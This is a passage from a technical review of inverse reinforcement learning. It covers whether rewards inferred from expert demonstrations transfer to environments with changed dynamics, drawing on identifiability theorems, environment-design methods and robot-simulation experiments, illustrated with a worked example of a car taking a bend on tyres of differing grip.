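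They replace the rank with an angle between subspaces. The shaping terms of an environment form a linear subspace U of the space of all rewards, and demonstrations from that environment determine the reward only up to adding an element of U. Principal angles generalise the angle between two planes to subspaces like these. Two such subspaces always share the constant rewards, so the first principal angle between them is zero. The second, θ₂, measures how close the subspaces are to sharing another direction, and it is positive exactly when the rank condition holds.

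Their main theorem says that if both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, then a learner that retrains on it in any environment falls short of the best attainable value by at most

ε = ε̂ / [η σ sin²(θ₂/2)].

Here η measures how strongly the bonus for unpredictability curves the objective, and σ measures how strongly behaviour responds to the reward. Each of the two experts confines the reward to a band around the true one, so the learner knows only that the reward lies where the bands cross. If the bands are almost parallel, this area is very long, and the rewards at its ends can differ greatly.

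The theorem is more useful for choosing what to aim for than for estimating how much data is enough. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a temperature of 1 and rewards of at most 1, just two of the factors in the bound multiply to about 2 × 10¹². Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the worst case. They also prove that, with K experts, an algorithm can reach a given ε̂ using a number of demonstrations per expert that grows as K/ε̂², up to logarithmic factors.

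In their experiment, one expert crossed a grid in a north wind and another in an east wind, and the learner had between 1,000 and a million demonstrations from each. As the wind got stronger, the two environments differed more, θ₂ increased, and the recovered reward came closer to the true one. The reward also transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with swapped controls.

A single expert also allows some transfer, provided the dynamics change only a little. For this case Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the shortfall in a new environment by

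ε = (2/η) max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max},

where D is the largest distance between two candidate rewards and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments. Small changes in the transition probabilities produce only small angles, and the angle enters as a square.

The bend shows the same pattern. The wrong reward from the grippy car's laps gives 1.65 for going fast and nothing for any outcome. A learner that retrains on it has a shortfall of only 0.0003 in a car that spins on 6 per cent of fast bends, 0.009 in one that spins on 10 per cent, and 1.02 in the worn car. Between the first two cars, the change from the grippy car grows fivefold and the shortfall grows roughly 25-fold. An engineer who tests a recovered reward only on slightly different tyres could easily conclude, wrongly, that it transfers.

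### Fixing the reward of an anchor action

Economists who infer preferences from sequences of choices often have only one environment. Their usual solution is to assume part of the reward. Hao and colleagues cite work by Rust in 1987 and by Hotz and Miller in 1993 as early examples, and state the assumption in a general form:

Σ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s),

where the sum runs over the actions. The analyst chooses an anchor policy μ and a function g, which fixes the average immediate reward under μ in each state. If μ always picks the same action, g is simply that action's reward. Recent work on inverse reinforcement learning uses the same device, and Hao and colleagues define the reward that their coupled estimator transfers only after fixing such an anchor.

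One expert is then enough. For an anchor action a₀, the inverse soft Bellman equation becomes

v(s) = g(s) − τ log π(a₀|s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a₀) v(s′).

The only unknown in the equation is v, and the equation has a single solution when the discount factor is below 1. Once the learner has v, the same equation gives the reward of every other action.

The result is only as accurate as the anchor. At the bend, the anchor action is going slow, with a reward of 0. There are no further choices at any of the three outcomes, so the anchor directly sets the reward for each one. The table shows the results of different assumptions when the learner has only the grippy car's laps.

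| Assumed rewards for fast exit, slow exit, spin | Implied reward for choosing to go fast | Probability of going fast, grippy car | Probability of going fast, worn car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, −4 (true) | 0 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 3, 1, −1 | −0.15 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Every row fits the grippy car's laps perfectly. Setting every unknown to zero yields the reward that transfers no better than a Q-function, even though it looks like the most neutral choice. An anchor is safe when the analyst knows the payoff or when the dynamics will not change. Laps from a second car can test an anchor, since the last two rows predict the wrong behaviour for that car.

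Other conventions select a reward without naming an anchor action. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks a least-squares representative from the rewards that fit and proves how accurately a finite sample recovers it. This gives the estimator a definite target, so it can be statistically consistent, but the target need not be the expert's actual reward.

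### Choosing where the expert drives next

If different dynamics are what a learner needs, it helps to choose them well. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner pick each environment after seeing the expert in the previous ones. The learner keeps a probability distribution over rewards R and chooses the dynamics P that solve

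max over P, min over π:  E_R[V*(R,P) − V^π(R,P)],

where V* is the best attainable value and V^π the value of policy π. The inner problem finds the best compromise between the rewards that are still plausible. The outer one finds the environment where even this compromise is expected to lose the most.

Suppose that after many laps in the grippy car the learner gives equal probability to two rewards. One is the true reward, and the other assigns 2.65 to both a spin and a fast exit, and 1 to a slow exit. In the worn car the best action differs between the two rewards, and the best compromise loses 0.75 on average. In the car that spins on 20 per cent of fast bends, going fast is best under both rewards, so the loss is zero. The rule therefore selects the worn car. It assigns no value to the other car, even though laps there would help distinguish the rewards, because a soft-optimal driver would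 go fast on 65 per cent of them under one reward and 84 per cent under the other.

In a maze with three goals and strips of lava, the expert always walked to the nearest goal, so demonstrations in one fixed maze could reveal only that goal. When the learner chose a new layout each time, it located all three goals and most of the lava after three mazes, with two demonstrations in each. Randomly generated mazes gave worse results, and some were impossible to solve.

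For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt AIRL. All environments share one state-only reward g, but each has its own shaping function h. Sharing g across environments whose dynamics can differ discourages the learner from encoding the dynamics in g. In place of the probability distribution over rewards, they use separate AIRL estimates from each environment.

They tested this method, ED-AIRL, on a continuous maze and three simulated robots, varying the walls, gravity or body. Every method received 50 demonstrations. These came from several environments for ED-AIRL, DR-AIRL (which picks environments at random) and the robust imitation method RIME, but only from the standard environment for the other methods. The table gives average scores in ten environments from which no method received demonstrations. A score of 100 matches the expert and 0 matches random behaviour.

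| Method | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED-AIRL | 71 ± 2 | 52 ± 4 | 35 ± 13 | 69 ± 12 |
| DR-AIRL | 53 ± 12 | 56 ± 4 | 40 ± 11 | 53 ± 5 |
| AIRL | 52 ± 7 | 34 ± 4 | 16 ± 7 | 44 ± 8 |
| RIME | −52 ± 3 | 53 ± 2 | −11 ± 9 | −4 ± 1 |
| GAIL | 17 ± 1 | 34 ± 1 | −6 ± 1 | 110 ± 1 |
| Behavioural cloning | 22 ± 0 | −6 ± 1 | −14 ± 1 | 130 ± 1 |

The standard errors come from five runs on the maze and ten on the robots. On all three robots, both methods that infer a reward from several environments beat AIRL with one environment. It is less clear that choosing the environments helps, since it beat random choice on the maze and the swimmer but did slightly worse, within the margin of error, on the other two robots. The swimmer results are also a reason not to treat reward inference as the safe default, because plain copying beat every method that retrained on a reward.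 Kleine Buening and colleagues found that the swimmer's copied behaviour was extremely robust to changes in gravity and body.

### An active method with a guarantee

Environment design had no proof that the resulting reward transfers. Villin and colleagues provide one for a different rule for selecting environments. They measure how sensitive the expert's behaviour in each environment is to each possible change in the reward. If a change doesn't affect behaviour in an environment, as with potential shaping, demonstrations from that environment carry no information about that change. The learner adds up the information it has collected so far and chooses the environment that would add the most relative to that total.

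At the bend, after 900 laps in the grippy car and 100 in the worn one, this gain is 0.0011 for another lap in the grippy car, 0.0025 for one in the third car and 0.01 for one in the worn car. The learner should request the next lap in the worn car, where a lap gives the most information about the penalty for a spin.

The calculation requires the expert's probabilities, which depend on the reward the learner is estimating. Villin and colleagues therefore split the procedure into two phases. In the warm-up phase, the learner goes through all the available environments in turn until it has a reliable first estimate of the reward. In the active phase, it calculates the gains from its current estimate, requests demonstrations where the gain is largest, and updates the estimate.

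Their theorem covers n rounds with m demonstrations each. If the warm-up takes up no more than half the rounds and m is not too large, then with high probability the worst shortfall across the available environments is of order

d⋆ d_U / (nm),

up to logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent aspects of the reward that the environments can reveal between them, and d⋆ is a similar number adjusted for noise. For fixed m the error falls as 1/n. It falls this fast because the shortfall grows with the square of the error in the reward, as it did for small changes of tyres, and that error itself shrinks as 1/√n. The bound doesn't grow with the number of available environments, although the warm-up does. If the learner simply keeps taking the environments in turn, the analysis guarantees only a bound proportional to their number.

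A second theorem covers environments outside the available set. It adds a term for aspects of the reward that matter in those environments but that no available environment reveals. More demonstrations don't reduce this term. It applies to the car with bald tyres, for example, if the driver may like driving fast.

Both theorems assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows the expert's temperature. Even at the bend, assuming the wrong temperature makes the learner's prediction wrong. Suppose the worn car's driver chooses with a temperature of 2, while the learner assumes 1 for both drivers. The observed lead is then −0.75, the learner calculates x − z = 5.33, and it predicts that the third car's driver will go fast with probability 0.70 instead of 0.65. Villin and colleagues extend their results to such errors, but the extended results include an additional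 term proportional to the expert's apparent suboptimality.

Their first experiments used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The learner could choose among ten dynamics and saw one demonstration per round for 100 rounds. The table shows the worst shortfall over 1,000 new dynamics, multiplied by 100. In the "uniform" sets, rewards transferred about equally badly between any two of the ten dynamics. In the "arbitrary" sets, some pairs were much more alike than others.

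| Method | Demonstrations from | Uniform | Arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active selection without warm-up | Chosen dynamics | 2.86 ± 0.02 | 12.63 ± 0.14 |
| Two-phase method | All in turn, then chosen | 2.93 ± 0.02 | 13.63 ± 0.15 |
| Environment design | Chosen dynamics | 3.32 ± 0.02 | 16.52 ± 0.22 |
| Round-robin | All in turn | 3.15 ± 0.02 | 19.59 ± 0.19 |
| IRL with fixed dynamics | One | 18.18 ± 0.16 | 24.36 ± 0.09 |
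| GAIL | One | 26.62 ± 0.37 | 96.06 ± 0.42 |
| Behavioural cloning | One | 15.05 ± 0.18 | 20.01 ± 0.10 |
| RIME | Several | 4.91 ± 0.03 | 24.47 ± 0.34 |

With demonstrations from one environment, inferring a reward and retraining on it did worse than cloning the expert in both kinds of set. With demonstrations from all ten environments in turn, reward inference had about a fifth of cloning's shortfall in the uniform sets but was barely ahead in the arbitrary ones. Choosing the demonstration environments carefully gave it a larger lead in the arbitrary sets. The selection concentrated on dynamics that resembled many of the others and on the one that resembled them least. When all ten dynamics provided the same information, every method did about equally well, so reward inference had no advantage.

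The theorem covers the two-phase method but not the version without a warm-up, which did slightly better. The theoretical length of the warm-up depends on unknown quantities, so Villin and colleagues used a third of the budget, which they consider too cautious.

The gap was wider in a second test with 100 mazes of 49 cells. Active selection without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the shortfall that taking the mazes in turn reached with 100, and the two-phase method caught up after about 60. The active rule often chose mazes whose goals were walled off. A soft-optimal expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, so the learner can infer that all the cells within reach are worth the same. Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule avoids such mazes because no policy can lose much in them.

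## Experiments that retrain a learner on a recovered reward

When the reward is a neural network and the dynamics are those of a simulated robot, nobody can check a rank condition by hand, so researchers test the reward by training on it. They usually infer a reward from an expert in the source environment, alter the robot's body or its surroundings, and train a new policy there on the recovered reward. They then score that policy with the true reward. A policy trained on the true reward in the altered environment shows how high the score could have been. Running the source policy there without retraining shows whether retraining on the recovered reward helped, though some studies omit this comparison.

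### The moved wall and the crippled ant

Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on two tasks that later work has reused. In one, a point has to reach a goal in a small maze. The target maze has its gap on the other side of the dividing wall, so the old route no longer works. In the other, a four-legged "ant" learns to run forwards and then loses the use of two legs. The intact ant can move sideways, but the crippled one has to turn its body before it can go forwards.

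Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran AIRL and their own successor to it, EAIRL, on both tasks. The table shows the mean score and standard deviation over five runs. Higher scores are better, and every policy was trained in the altered environment.

| Reward used for retraining | Reward depends on | Maze | Crippled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
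| True reward | States and actions (ant) | −4.98 ± 0.29 | 433 ± 14 |
| AIRL | States | −8.07 ± 0.50 | 176 ± 27 |
| AIRL | States and actions | −19.28 ± 2.03 | 46 ± 14 |
| EAIRL | States and actions | −7.01 ± 0.61 | 348 ± 43 |

Restricting AIRL's reward to states nearly quadrupled its score on the ant, as expected if the unrestricted reward had encoded the intact ant's dynamics. The score was still only 41 per cent of what was attainable. Qureshi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the true reward's penalty on large torques. A reward that ignores actions can't include that penalty, and the retrained ant moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over. The ant task therefore violates the assumption in AIRL's theorem that the true reward depends only on states.

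The state-action version of AIRL imitated the expert better than the state-only version in the source environment, so choosing a reward by imitation score would have selected the one that transferred worse. With 20 demonstrations on the intact ant, the state-action version scored 646 and the state-only version 271, compared with 935 for the expert. The gap was wider on HalfCheetah, a running robot, where the state-action version scored 1,826 and the state-only version 121.

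EAIRL keeps the dependence on actions but replaces AIRL's free shaping function with an estimate of empowerment, which measures how strongly the agent's choice of action influences the next state. With Φ for empowerment, the function inside the discriminator becomes

f(s,a,s′) = r(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The learner estimates Φ from its own transitions, and an extra training term pushes it towards states with high empowerment. This brought the retrained policy to 81 per cent of the attainable score on the ant task.

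The formula also indicates when the method should fail. If the learner ends up matching the expert, f averages to log π(a|s), and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)].

This is the inverse soft Bellman equation with empowerment in place of the expert's values, so the recovered reward is correct only if the two differ by a constant. That may be a fair approximation for a running robot, since an ant on its back can influence little and earns little reward. It is a bad approximation for the driver at the bend, because none of the three outcomes leaves the driver anything to choose, so empowerment is zero in all of them. The recovered reward is therefore again 1.65 for going fast, which transfers no better than copying the expert.

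Qureshi and colleagues did not move the source policy over without retraining, so their scores don't show how much retraining gained over a copy.

### A gridworld with swapped controls

The closest thing to a direct contest between the two routes is a small test by Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Point Imitation Learning*. Their algorithm, P²IL, works with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Instead of alternating between reward and policy as adversarial methods do, P²IL adjusts the cost and a Q-function together, by maximising one concave objective, and then updates the policy:

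π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) exp(−αQ(s,a)),

where α is a step size and the minus sign favours actions with low cost. The imitating policy is therefore built from Q-functions, and the same run also returns an explicit cost. Both products come from one algorithm and one set of demonstrations, so a difference between them after transfer can't come from the data.

The source and target grids have the same cells and the same true cost, but in the target "down" and "left" swap effects, as do "up" and "right". Viano and colleagues compared several policies in the target grid under the true cost. The policy that was optimal for the recovered cost was also optimal for the true cost. The expert's source policy and the policy that imitated it both did poorly.

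The imitator's failure is almost inevitable, because pressing the old key for "up" now moves the agent right. The success of the agent retrained on the recovered cost is more informative, because that cost must have depended largely on where the agent was. A cost attached entirely to actions would have made the agent keep pressing the old keys, as happens with an action-based reward in Fu and colleagues' three-state proof, where two actions also swap destinations. The recovered cost need not have been accurate, because many wrong costs still rank the routes correctly and so give the same best route.

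Viano and colleagues warn that they "do not expect this fact to be true in general", because the algorithm does nothing about cost shaping. They still consider P²IL promising for transfer because, unlike IQ-Learn, it recovers a cost without knowledge of the environment or further interaction with it. However, a cost fitted to the expert's choices can depend on the source dynamics.

### Better imitation with a less transferable reward

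In 2024, Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the rank test for AIRL, also examined how the recovered reward depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm that trains AIRL's policy. They compared proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which in its standard form maximises reward alone, with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored transitions and adds the bonus for unpredictability.

For imitation SAC was clearly better. On four simulated robots, with five random seeds each, AIRL with SAC learned faster than AIRL with PPO and came close to the expert's score. Zhang and colleagues then took the recovered rewards to altered environments and tried both algorithms for the retraining too, which gave four combinations. They used five pairs of environments:

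| Source | Target |
|---|---|
| Maze with the gap on the right | Maze with the gap on the left |
| Maze with the gap on the right | More complicated maze ("Multi") |
| More complicated maze ("Double") | More complicated maze ("Multi") |
| Intact ant | Ant with disabled legs |
| Intact ant | Ant with legs twice as long |

In all five pairs, the best combination was a hybrid that recovered the reward with PPO and retrained on it with SAC. It nearly matched a policy trained with SAC on the true reward, and it beat a behavioural-cloning policy transferred unchanged. Rewards recovered with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm was used for retraining. Each result comes from five seeds. The hybrid also did consistently well with rewards saved at six points late in training, so its success doesn't depend on stopping at one particular point.

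Part of the hybrid's lead comes from the retraining algorithm, since the same PPO-recovered reward gave a weaker policy when PPO also did the retraining. A low transfer score can therefore result from a bad reward or from poor retraining, and Zhang and colleagues argue for this reason that earlier comparisons treated AIRL unfairly.

The reason SAC recovers a worse reward is less certain. Their theorem attributes this to the bonus for unpredictability, assuming that the expert ignores the bonus. But SAC also differs from PPO in reusing old data, and in the imitation tests the SAC version made several policy updates per discriminator update. A learner that becomes competent quickly gives its discriminator few examples of bad behaviour, and this alone could make the reward worse. Testing an algorithm that reuses data but has no bonus would help to separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues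 tried one, TD3, but found that its gradients vanished during imitation.

### Rewards that mislead under the original dynamics

A recovered reward can fail even in the environment it came from. Luo and colleagues showed how this happens with GAIL on HalfCheetah. They saved the discriminator every five iterations as the learner progressed from random movement to expert running. They also trained a separate policy on the true reward in the same environment and kept samples of its behaviour from every stage of training. They then scored all of these samples with each saved discriminator.

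Discriminators from early in training were good at detecting clumsy behaviour. The converged ones could still distinguish skilled running from the expert's, but they could no longer detect clumsy behaviour, and they gave it a higher reward than skilled running. Such a reward misleads a learner that retrains from scratch, even when gravity, the body and the task are unchanged. If a reward has this flaw, a poor score after a change of dynamics is not evidence about the effect of that change.

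Luo and colleagues measured the problem with reward consistency, the share of training updates for which a recovered reward and the true one agree on whether the policy improved. Random guessing would score about 0.5. For the transfer test, they drew 20 values of gravity between 5.3 and 18, where normal gravity is 9.8, and picked one at random for each episode. They retrained with PPO, using at least three seeds per method.

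| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARL | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| GAIL | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| GAIL with stored samples | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

GAIL with stored samples trains its discriminator against all of the learner's past behaviour to counter forgetting. This helped on three robots and hurt on HalfCheetah. DARL, which averages the rewards from its saved discriminators, has a large lead in the table, but the measure favours rewards that train well because Luo and colleagues judge each reward on the policies it produced. A policy that improves steadily gives many easy agreements, while one whose performance fluctuates gives almost random ones.

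Scores on the true reward follow much the same pattern. Policies retrained on DARL's reward did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, and learned faster. Retraining on the other recovered rewards did not produce a working policy. Luo and colleagues also ran GAIL's source policy under the new gravities without retraining, and claim only that DARL's score is "not lower" than this policy's.

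A further experiment on HalfCheetah tested DARL without its penalty on information about the next state. The averaged reward could still train a policy under the original gravity, but a learner under changed gravity learned nothing from it. Averaging saved discriminators therefore helps with forgetting but does not remove the dynamics from the reward. The results were also sensitive to the penalty's strength, and someone without the true reward has no target score for tuning it.

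AIRL's reward nearly matched the true reward in Zhang and colleagues' hybrid, gave 41 per cent of the attainable score on the ant in Qureshi and colleagues' runs, and failed completely here. The three studies don't contradict one another, because they used different robots, changes and retraining algorithms. But their results vary too widely to give a typical loss for AIRL.

### New combinations of dynamics and goals

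More recent methods come much closer to expert performance, but they use more help from the target environment. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) covers changes of goal as well as dynamics. For example, the learner may have to drive a car with worn tyres on a motorway when the only recordings are of a car with good grip on a motorway and a car with worn tyres in town.

ConTraIRL trains two neural networks on the states in the experts' recordings. The first network's summary of a state should reflect the dynamics and ignore the goal, and the second's should do the reverse. The reward for a state is its similarity to expert states recorded under the same dynamics plus its similarity to expert states recorded with the same goal. Both comparisons use states from the same phase of the task, such as standing, walking or running. The environment supplies labels for the dynamics, the goal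 and the phase.

Gui and colleagues compared it with TraIRL, PCIL and SFM on four simulated robots. TraIRL learns a reward from a single shared summary, PCIL derives a reward from similarity to expert behaviour, and SFM matches expert states without learning an explicit reward. A score of 1 equals the expert's true return.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Walker | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConTraIRL | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
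| PCIL | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| SFM | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| TraIRL | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

When the goal stayed fixed and only the dynamics changed, TraIRL scored between 0.96 and 0.98 and ConTraIRL scored 0.97 on every robot. Both methods nearly equalled the expert, and separating dynamics from goals did not improve the scores. This result is the relevant one for the problem of the two cars.

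But neither method had to rely on a reward from the source alone. ConTraIRL learns its reward while practising in the source and target environments together, and by default the learner also sees 20 per cent of the states from one expert run in the target. Gui and colleagues call these states anchors, which have nothing to do with the anchor actions that fix a reward's free part. On HalfCheetah, with new combinations of dynamics and goals, the scores depended heavily on them:

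| Share of the target expert's states | ConTraIRL | SFM | TraIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| None | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Every method failed when given no expert states from the target, a case Gui and colleagues say is outside the scope of their work. Their result is evidence that a learner can combine source demonstrations with a few expert states from the target, but it gives little support to the idea that a reward transfers by itself. Learning an explicit reward also did not determine how the methods ranked, since SFM, which does not learn one, did far better than TraIRL when both were given 20 per cent of the states.

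A harder test used a simulated robot arm that feeds a person, brings a drink or scratches an itch, with obstacles in new places. ConTraIRL succeeded in 62 per cent of attempts, SFM in 31, PCIL in 25 and TraIRL in 4.

### How an error in the reward reaches the target

Even a method that identifies the right reward has to estimate it from limited data. Hao and colleagues work out what such an error does to the target policy and how a learner can reduce the damage. They fix the reward's free part with an anchor, as economists do, so that exactly one reward is correct. The source problem then comes down to finding a function q₁ that solves

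q₁ = u + γ₁P₁q₁.

Here u combines the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities with the reward assumed for the anchor, and P₁ averages over the next state in the source and over the anchor policy's action there. A fixed linear formula turns q₁ into the reward r. The target Q-function solves

Q₂ = r + γ₂P₂V₂,

where P₂ averages over next states in the target and V₂ is the soft value computed from Q₂.

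The obvious procedure is to solve the first equation, freeze the reward and then solve the second. In practice the first fit stops short and leaves a residual,

b₁ = u + γ₁P₁q₁ − q₁.

The error passes into the reward and accumulates over all future steps in the target problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 at every step shifts the target values by 1. Hao and colleagues call this a first-order effect because the error in the target values grows in proportion to the residual.

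The residual also contains the information needed to undo the damage. Take a source with one state that always leads back to itself, with u = 1 and γ₁ = 0.9, so the correct q₁ is 10. If the fit stops at 9, the residual is 1 + 8.1 − 9 = 0.1. Dividing by 1 − 0.9 gives 1, which is exactly what is missing. With many states, a matrix inverse replaces the division:

(I − γ₁P₁)⁻¹ b₁ = q₁* − q₁,

where q₁* is the correct solution. If the learner converts this difference into a reward and adds it to the target equation, the faulty q₁ cancels and the correct reward remains.

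Hao and colleagues' coupled estimator solves for q₁ and Q₂ together in a single minimax problem that penalises violations of both equations. Near the solution, eliminating the source unknowns from this problem produces the same correction, so it doesn't have to be added by hand. The first-order effect of the residual disappears, leaving only terms of the order of squared errors.

The cancellation relies on P₁, which the learner has to estimate from source data. Errors in P₁ and in the target transitions still affect the target to first order under both procedures. The joint problem is also larger and harder to estimate, so Hao and colleagues don't claim that it does better on every finite dataset. Both procedures converge to the reward that the anchor selects, so if the analyst has assumed the wrong payoff for the anchor, solving the equations together gives a better estimate of the wrong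 reward.

They tested the idea in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of treatments. The target differed from the source in its clinical transitions, discount factor and temperature. The learner had 25,000 target episodes without rewards and between 2,500 and 12,500 source episodes. The table gives results for 2,500 source episodes, averaged over 10 datasets with 10 optimisation seeds each. Regret is the shortfall from the best policy in the target.

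| Target temperature | Regret, one after the other | Regret, jointly | Squared error in state values, one after the other | Squared error in state values, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.171 | 0.168 | 83.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 | 72.8 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 | 22.6 | 2.9 |

Solving jointly cut the error in the values by about 90 per cent but the regret by only 1 to 4 per cent. A policy depends on differences between the values of actions, so an error that shifts all of them equally does not change the policy. This explanation is consistent with Hao and colleagues' breakdown at the lowest temperature, where almost all of the error in the state values came from misestimating the values of the actions the policy chose, and almost none from choosing the wrong actions. A hospital could predict how patients will fare considerably better by solving jointly, but the treatments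 would hardly change.

The variant that starts from the sequential solution and learns a correction matched the joint method's regret with a less accurate reward. At the lowest temperature, its squared reward error was 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the sequential solution.

### Equal access to the target environment

When a policy retrained on a recovered reward beats a copied one, it has usually also had the advantage of experience in the target environment. In the maze, ant and changed-gravity experiments, the retrained learner practised in the target environment by reinforcement learning, while the copied policy had no experience there. In the gridworld, the successful policy was also the best one for the target's controls.

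The two cars show how much the experience contributes. Suppose the learner knows the true reward and drives the worn car fast around the bend ten times. It will spin about five times, and its estimate of p, the chance of a spin, will have a standard error of 0.16. The lead of fast over slow is 2 − 7p, so the learner will typically estimate a lead between −2.6 and −0.4 and go fast with a probability between 0.07 and 0.40. The correct probability is 0.18. Ten laps are enough to improve greatly on the copy's 0.84, but before them the learner has no basis for choosing a probability.

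The same ten laps don't help a learner that has only a Q-function from the grippy car. The Q-function's lead of 1.65 contains no separate figure for a spin, so a learner that has counted five spins has no penalty to assign to them. To use the count, it would first have to extract a reward and retrain, which is inverse reinforcement learning with a Q-function as an intermediate step. A correct reward has the advantage of letting the learner use target experience that comes without rewards.

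This matters less where such experience is dangerous or unavailable. The five spins are harmless in a simulator but not on a public road. Without target data, or at least a model of the target, the learner can't retrain, and the copied policy may be the only one it has. Sometimes that policy is good enough, as it was for the simulated swimmer that Kleine Buening and colleagues tested.

Among these experiments, the comparison between ConTraIRL and SFM comes closest to giving both methods equal access. Both used the same expert states from the target, and ConTraIRL, which has an explicit reward, scored 0.05 to 0.07 higher on the four robots. But SFM matches features of the expert's states rather than fitting a Q-function to the expert's choices. Hao and colleagues gave all their methods identical data, but each one infers a reward and retrains on it.

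A fair test of the two routes would give both the same source demonstrations, the same number of target transitions without rewards and the same reinforcement learning algorithm. One learner would retrain on a recovered reward. The other would run an online Q-based method such as IQ-Learn in the target, with the expert's transitions still coming from the source. None of these experiments makes that comparison. The outcome is hard to predict because the Q-based learner would train on transitions from two sets of dynamics, while the retrained learner would depend on a reward that may encode one of them.

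## Inferring a reward while assuming the wrong dynamics

Suppose a driver moves from the grippy car to the worn one without noticing the difference. The driver still expects a spin on 5 per cent of fast bends, so goes fast with probability 0.84 and now spins on 42 per cent of laps. An engineer who studies these laps knows that the true chance of a spin on a fast bend is 0.5, and that the two exits are worth 3 and 1. If the engineer assumes that the driver knows the tyres equally well, the reward z for a spin must satisfy

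0.5 × 3 + 0.5z − 1 = 1.65,

so z = 2.3 instead of −4. The driver hates spinning, but the engineer concludes that a spin is nearly as good as a clean fast exit.

More generally, if the driver believes the chance of a spin is q and the learner assumes it is p, the inferred difference in reward between a fast exit and a spin is 7q/p instead of 7. The same formula applies whether the driver misjudged the car or the learner is wrong about which car the driver had. The inferred difference can also be too large, which happens when q is greater than p. For example, a driver of the grippy car who believes its tyres are worn appears to value a spin at −67.

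Retraining on the reward of 2.3 in the worn car reproduces the driver's 0.84, so the reward seems to explain the data. But on the bald tyres, which spin on 80 per cent of fast bends and 40 per cent of slow ones, the retrained learner goes fast with probability 0.72 instead of the correct 0.17.

Demonstrations from a second car don't help if the driver mistakes every car for the grippy one. The lead for going fast is then 1.65 in both cars, and a state-only reward can explain this only if it assigns the same value to a spin and a fast exit. A third car would seem to confirm this, because the driver would go fast with probability 0.84 there too.

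The guarantee that Villin and colleagues give for imperfect experts is of little help here. It requires that some reward close to the true one explain the expert's behaviour, but the rewards that explain this driver's behaviour in both cars contain no penalty for spinning.

### Matching the expert's visits

Maximum causal entropy IRL treats inference as a matching problem. It describes each state by features, such as the car's speed, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Many policies may produce the same expected feature totals as the expert. The method picks the one with the highest causal entropy, which is the expected discounted sum of −log π(a|s). Viano and colleagues use one feature per state, so the learner has to match the expert's state occupancy:

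maximise E_π[Σ −γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ)], subject to ρ_π(s) = ρ_E(s) for every state s.

The multipliers on the constraints are the inferred rewards. The algorithm starts with arbitrary rewards and computes the soft-optimal policy for them in the learner's environment. It then raises the reward of states that this policy visits less often than the expert does and lowers the reward of states it visits more often. It repeats both steps until the visit frequencies match.

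If expert and learner share an environment, the expert's own policy satisfies the constraints. If their dynamics differ, there may be no policy that satisfies them. For example, the learner in the worn car can't leave the bend at high speed as often as the driver of the grippy car does.

When the engineer runs the algorithm anyway, the probability of going fast settles at 0.84, which matches the driver's slow exits. But every further update raises the reward for a fast exit and lowers the reward for a spin by the same amount. These changes cancel because a fast bend in the worn car is equally likely to end either way. The policy therefore stays the same while the gap between the two rewards grows without limit, and the inferred penalty for a spin depends on when the engineer stops the program.

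Viano and colleagues give a rank test for whether a match exists. It checks whether the equations for how often a policy enters each state have a solution. As stated, the test doesn't require the solution's values to be probabilities between 0 and 1. If the recordings showed only whether the car left the bend fast, a match in the worn car would need a learner that goes fast with probability 0.80/0.5 = 1.6, and the test would still pass.

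### What a mismatch can cost

When a match does exist, Viano and colleagues bound the loss by

γ R_max d / (1 − γ)².

The loss compares two policies in the learner's environment under the true reward. The method learns one from an optimal expert in that environment and the other from an optimal expert in a different one. R_max is the largest absolute reward. Each state-action pair has a total absolute difference between the two sets of outcome probabilities, and d is the largest of these totals. For the two cars, d is |0.95 − 0.5| + |0.05 − 0.5| = 0.9. The squared term appears because small deviations accumulate over time and each can affect all later rewards.

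Since the reward depends only on states, a learner that visits states as often as the expert did earns the same reward. The loss is therefore the best value attainable in the learner's environment minus the value the expert attained in its own. If the expert was optimal and its car allowed a higher value than the learner's car does, the learner can never exactly match the expert's visits.

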